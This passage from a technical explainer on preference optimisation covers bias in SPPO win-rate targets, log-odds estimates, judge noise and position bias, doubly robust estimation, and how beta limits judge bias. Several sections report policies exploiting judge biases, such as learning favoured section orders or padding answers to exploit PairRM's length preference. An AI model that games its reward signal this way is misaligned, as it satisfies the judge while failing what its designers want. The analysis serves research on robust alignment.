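The estimate of y's win rate averages over all K sampled responses, including y itself, which counts as a tie. On average, this multiplies the win rate's distance from ½ by (K − 1)/K. With K = 5, a true win rate of 0.8 becomes 0.74, which has the same effect on the target as raising β by 25%. With K = 2, it becomes 0.65, which has the same effect as doubling β.

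Keeping only the best and worst responses introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose the preference model ranks all responses strictly, so the higher-ranked one always wins. The best of five then has an estimated win rate of 4.5/5 = 0.9, but its true win rate averages 5/6, or about 0.83.

The approximation of log Z can be much further off. Wu and colleagues derive it for two extremes. If every preference is an independent coin flip, all win rates approach ½ and β log Z is ½. With a strict ranking, win rates are quantiles, so Z has the formula given earlier for quantile rewards, and β log Z is 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.001, the value they used. With a strict ranking and β = 0.001, a response with an estimated win rate of 0.9 should become less likely, with a target log-ratio of −93. SPPO's target is +400, which would raise a response's probability from e⁻⁴⁰⁰ to 1. Since training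 makes only one pass over about 20,000 prompts per round, the learning rate and the number of steps probably limit the policy's movement more than β does.

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant need not be exact because it acts as a baseline. This is only approximately true for SPPO, because it trains on the extremes of each group and its policy moves away from π_t during the round.

One experiment tested the effect of noise by estimating win rates from either two or all five responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 17.1%.

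| Round | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 28.5% |

These differences are smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points expected from 805 win-or-loss comparisons. However, both versions used all five responses to choose the best and worst, so the test changed only the size of the target, not which responses the policy learned to favour. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes SPPO's targets as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

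### Why log-odds need more verdicts

An average of verdicts is an unbiased estimate of a win probability, but a Bradley-Terry reward needs its log-odds:

r(y) − r(y′) = log[P/(1 − P)].

For P = 0.8, the log-odds are 1.386. The table shows the estimates a developer can get by collecting five verdicts and taking the log-odds of y's share of the wins. The last column uses a standard correction, which adds half a win and half a loss before taking the log-odds.

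| Wins out of 5 | Probability | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | infinite | 2.398 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 1.386 | 1.099 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.051 | −0.405 | −0.336 |
| 1 | 0.006 | −1.386 | −1.099 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | minus infinity | −2.398 |

All five verdicts favour y about a third of the time, and the estimated reward difference is then infinite. The corrected estimate averages 1.280, which is finite but still biased. No formula can remove the bias completely, because the average of any function of m verdicts is a polynomial in P and the log-odds is not. With many verdicts, the bias of the uncorrected estimate is approximately

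(2P − 1)/(2mP(1 − P)),

apart from the rare cases where it is infinite. At P = 0.8 this is 1.9/m, so the estimate exaggerates the preference.

Averaging over opponents before taking the log-odds causes a separate error, which more verdicts do not remove. If y beats two opponents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, its average log-odds is 1.52, but the log-odds of its average win rate is 1.39.

Training a reward model does not require taking the log-odds of a small sample. The training loss is linear in each verdict, so even one verdict per pair gives an unbiased gradient of that loss, and the network pools information across many pairs. Overfitting can still lead to infinite reward differences, as it does in DPO.

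Unlike a win rate, a Bradley-Terry reward also needs no sampled opponents in training, because the opponent's reward r(y′) does not depend on y and can be dropped. This may explain a pattern in the experiments of Zhang and Ranganath, who trained policies on win rates and on log-odds across two datasets and four values of β. In most settings they sampled one opponent per response, and the plain win rate gave the better policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. When they used a reward model and dropped the opponent for the log-odds, log-odds did better in 6 of 8. Log-odds magnify differences between opponents when P is close to 0 or 1, so sampling only one opponent should hurt them more. But several differences were small, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that no choice was systematically best.

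### Repeat noise and presentation

A judge's verdict can change when it assesses the same response twice or when the same content is presented differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured these two effects separately. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order of sections, the wording or the formatting but not the facts. Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every version from 1 to 10. The judges also scored each original plan five times. All calls used a temperature of zero, which is meant to minimise randomness.

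The table shows the variance of the scores for medium- and high-quality plans, pooled over the judges.

| Travellers | Exact repeats | Different presentations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 |

With eight travellers, the variance across presentations was 1.10, which is 2.6 times the variance across repeats (0.42). Each version received one score, so the 1.10 should also include repeat noise. Subtracting that noise leaves roughly 0.68 for presentation alone. The judges differed greatly. Gemini gave identical scores on every repeat, but its variance across presentations with eight travellers was about 1.5. For one plan, changing only the order in which the text discussed the travellers raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

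Repeated calls cannot reveal an error that is the same in every call. If a developer uses F presentations and makes M calls with each, the variance is

presentation variance/F + repeat variance/(FM),

which has the same form as the formula for opponents and verdicts. The table applies it to the figures for eight travellers. The last column gives the chance that GRPO reinforces a below-average response or discourages an above-average one, for a response one standard deviation from the mean of a group of eight. It uses a formula from Zheng and colleagues that treats judge errors as independent and normally distributed, and it assumes that true scores have a standard deviation of one point.

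| Judge calls | Error variance | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 1.10 | 15% |
| 8 calls, same presentation | 0.73 | 11% |
| 8 calls, different presentations | 0.14 | 0.2% |

Developers can vary the judge's prompt freely, but the presentation of a response is harder to deal with because the policy chooses it. If the judge favours a certain order of sections, the policy can learn to use that order. To average this out, a developer would have to judge several rewrites of each response. Even then, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the average converges to what the judge values, which may differ from what the designer wants.

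Their training results also suggest that lower variance alone does not ensure a better trained model. For Gemini at eight travellers, scoring with a fixed rubric had a presentation variance of 0.82, compared with 1.57 for direct scoring. Yet a 30-billion-parameter model reached a group utility of 6.31 when trained on rubric scores and 6.50 when trained on direct scores. Their own method, which scores each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixes the travellers' weights before it is given any response, reached 7.07.

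### Swapping the order of the answers

Pairwise judges may also favour whichever answer comes first, which is known as position bias. Zheng and colleagues cite this as a known fault of language-model judges, but their experiment scored single plans and did not test it.

Suppose response y should win with probability 0.8, and being shown first adds 0.1 to a response's win probability. If y always comes first, its estimated win rate converges to 0.9. Asking once in each order gives y win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. If a deterministic judge always picks the first of two close responses, asking in both orders gives each response one win, so the pair counts as a tie.

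Choosing the order at random also removes the bias on average. Using both orders has a slightly lower variance, 0.075 instead of 0.080 for two verdicts. It also guarantees that the estimated probabilities of y beating y′ and of y′ beating y sum to one. The method of Munos and colleagues assumes this property, but a language model that is given the two answers in sequence may not have it.

Swapping the order of the two answers and averaging the results does not always recover the exact probability. Suppose the judge's true probability of preferring an answer is 0.8, and being shown first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. The measured probability is then 0.916 when the answer is first and 0.595 when it is second, which average 0.756. The remaining bias no longer favours either answer, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is. Swapping also does not correct a preference for long answers,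 because a response has the same length in either position.

### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate, from stored comparisons, how often a new policy would beat the reference policy without collecting new verdicts. Each comparison contains two responses from the reference policy, Y₁ and Y₂, and a verdict Z that is 1 if Y₁ won and 0 otherwise.

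- The *direct estimator* samples a response y from the new policy and asks a preference model P̂ how likely it is to beat the stored responses: ½[P̂(y ≻ Y₁) + P̂(y ≻ Y₂)]. It is unbiased if the preference model is correct.
- The *importance-sampling estimator* uses the stored verdicts and reweights the winner: ½[w(Y₁)Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z)], where w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). It is unbiased if the reference probabilities are correct. They may not be if another model, or a mixture of models, wrote the stored responses.
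- The *combined estimator* is the direct estimator plus ½[w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)][Z − P̂(Y₁ ≻ Y₂)].

The added term measures how much the stored verdicts differ from the preference model's predictions. If the preference model is correct, these differences average to zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the term's average is exactly the correction the direct estimator needs. The combined estimator is therefore unbiased if either the preference model or the weights are correct, which is why Xu and colleagues call it doubly robust.

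The running example confirms this. The stored responses come from the policy (0.5, 0.5), and the new policy is (0.8, 0.2). People prefer A to B 73% of the time, so the new policy's true win rate is 0.569. The incorrect preference model predicts that people prefer A 63% of the time, and the incorrect reference policy is (0.6, 0.4).

| Preference model | Reference policy | Direct | Importance sampling | Combined |
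|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 0.569 | 0.506 | 0.569 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.560 |

When both ingredients are wrong, the combined estimator still has the smallest error here, because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two ingredients. This robustness comes with more variance than the direct estimator has. With both ingredients correct, the variance per comparison is 0.007 for the direct estimator, 0.042 for the combined one and 0.085 for importance sampling.

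Position bias can keep the correction from working. If the preference model adds 0.1 to whichever response comes first, the combined estimate is 0.1 too high even with correct weights. The added term multiplies this constant error by w(Y₁) − w(Y₂), which averages zero, so it does not remove the error on average. Averaging the preference model over both orders does.

Xu and colleagues tested the combined estimator on film reviews, where they could compute the true win rate, 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the error fell substantially with more data if at least one of the two was correct, but hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

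They then trained policies to maximise the combined estimate minus β times the KL divergence. Their bound on the policy's shortfall contains the product of the two errors, whereas the bound for PPO contains the full error of the reward model. In practice they clip the importance weights, which brings back some bias. They also use GRPO's KL estimate, whose gradient follows the forward KL if the code differentiates the estimate directly.

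On summarisation, where the available reference model did not match the data, a GPT-4o judge preferred their policy to seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly matched DPO. These results fit the theory, since DPO relies on a correct reference policy, but they depend on the judgement of another language model.

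### What β can limit

A larger β reduces the damage from a biased judge, as it does with a biased reward model. Suppose a concise response has a true win rate of 0.6 and a padded one 0.5, but a bias towards length leads the judge to give the padded one 0.7. The table shows the odds of the padded response against the concise one, assuming the reference policy gives them equal probability.

| β | Accurate judge | Biased judge |
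|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

Something similar may have happened in Wu and colleagues' experiments. After three rounds, PairRM ranked the policy trained with IPO above the one trained with SPPO. But the IPO policy's answers were longer (2,760 characters versus 2,163), and its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was lower (20.1% versus 28.5%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers.

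SPPO also replaces its reference policy every round, so β limits only the movement within each round. *RSPO* (2025) notes that PairRM may be unreliable on unfamiliar responses and proposes a penalty for moving away from the original reference policy to reduce over-optimisation.

Random noise in the verdicts does not move the optimum unless the code divides by the group's standard deviation. A larger β does not reduce this noise. In the self-play example, using raw verdicts instead of exact probabilities adds 0.021 to the variance of each sample, whatever β is. More opponents, more verdicts or larger batches reduce the noise. A large β can keep a series of unlucky updates from moving the policy far, but it limits movement towards the true preferences just as much.

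Whether a judge's errors act as noise or bias depends on whether they change between updates. If one stored verdict is reused for several passes, its error stays the same and acts as a bias. The same is true of a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its errors look like noise across different presentations, but they are fixed for any particular response, and the policy can learn to exploit them.
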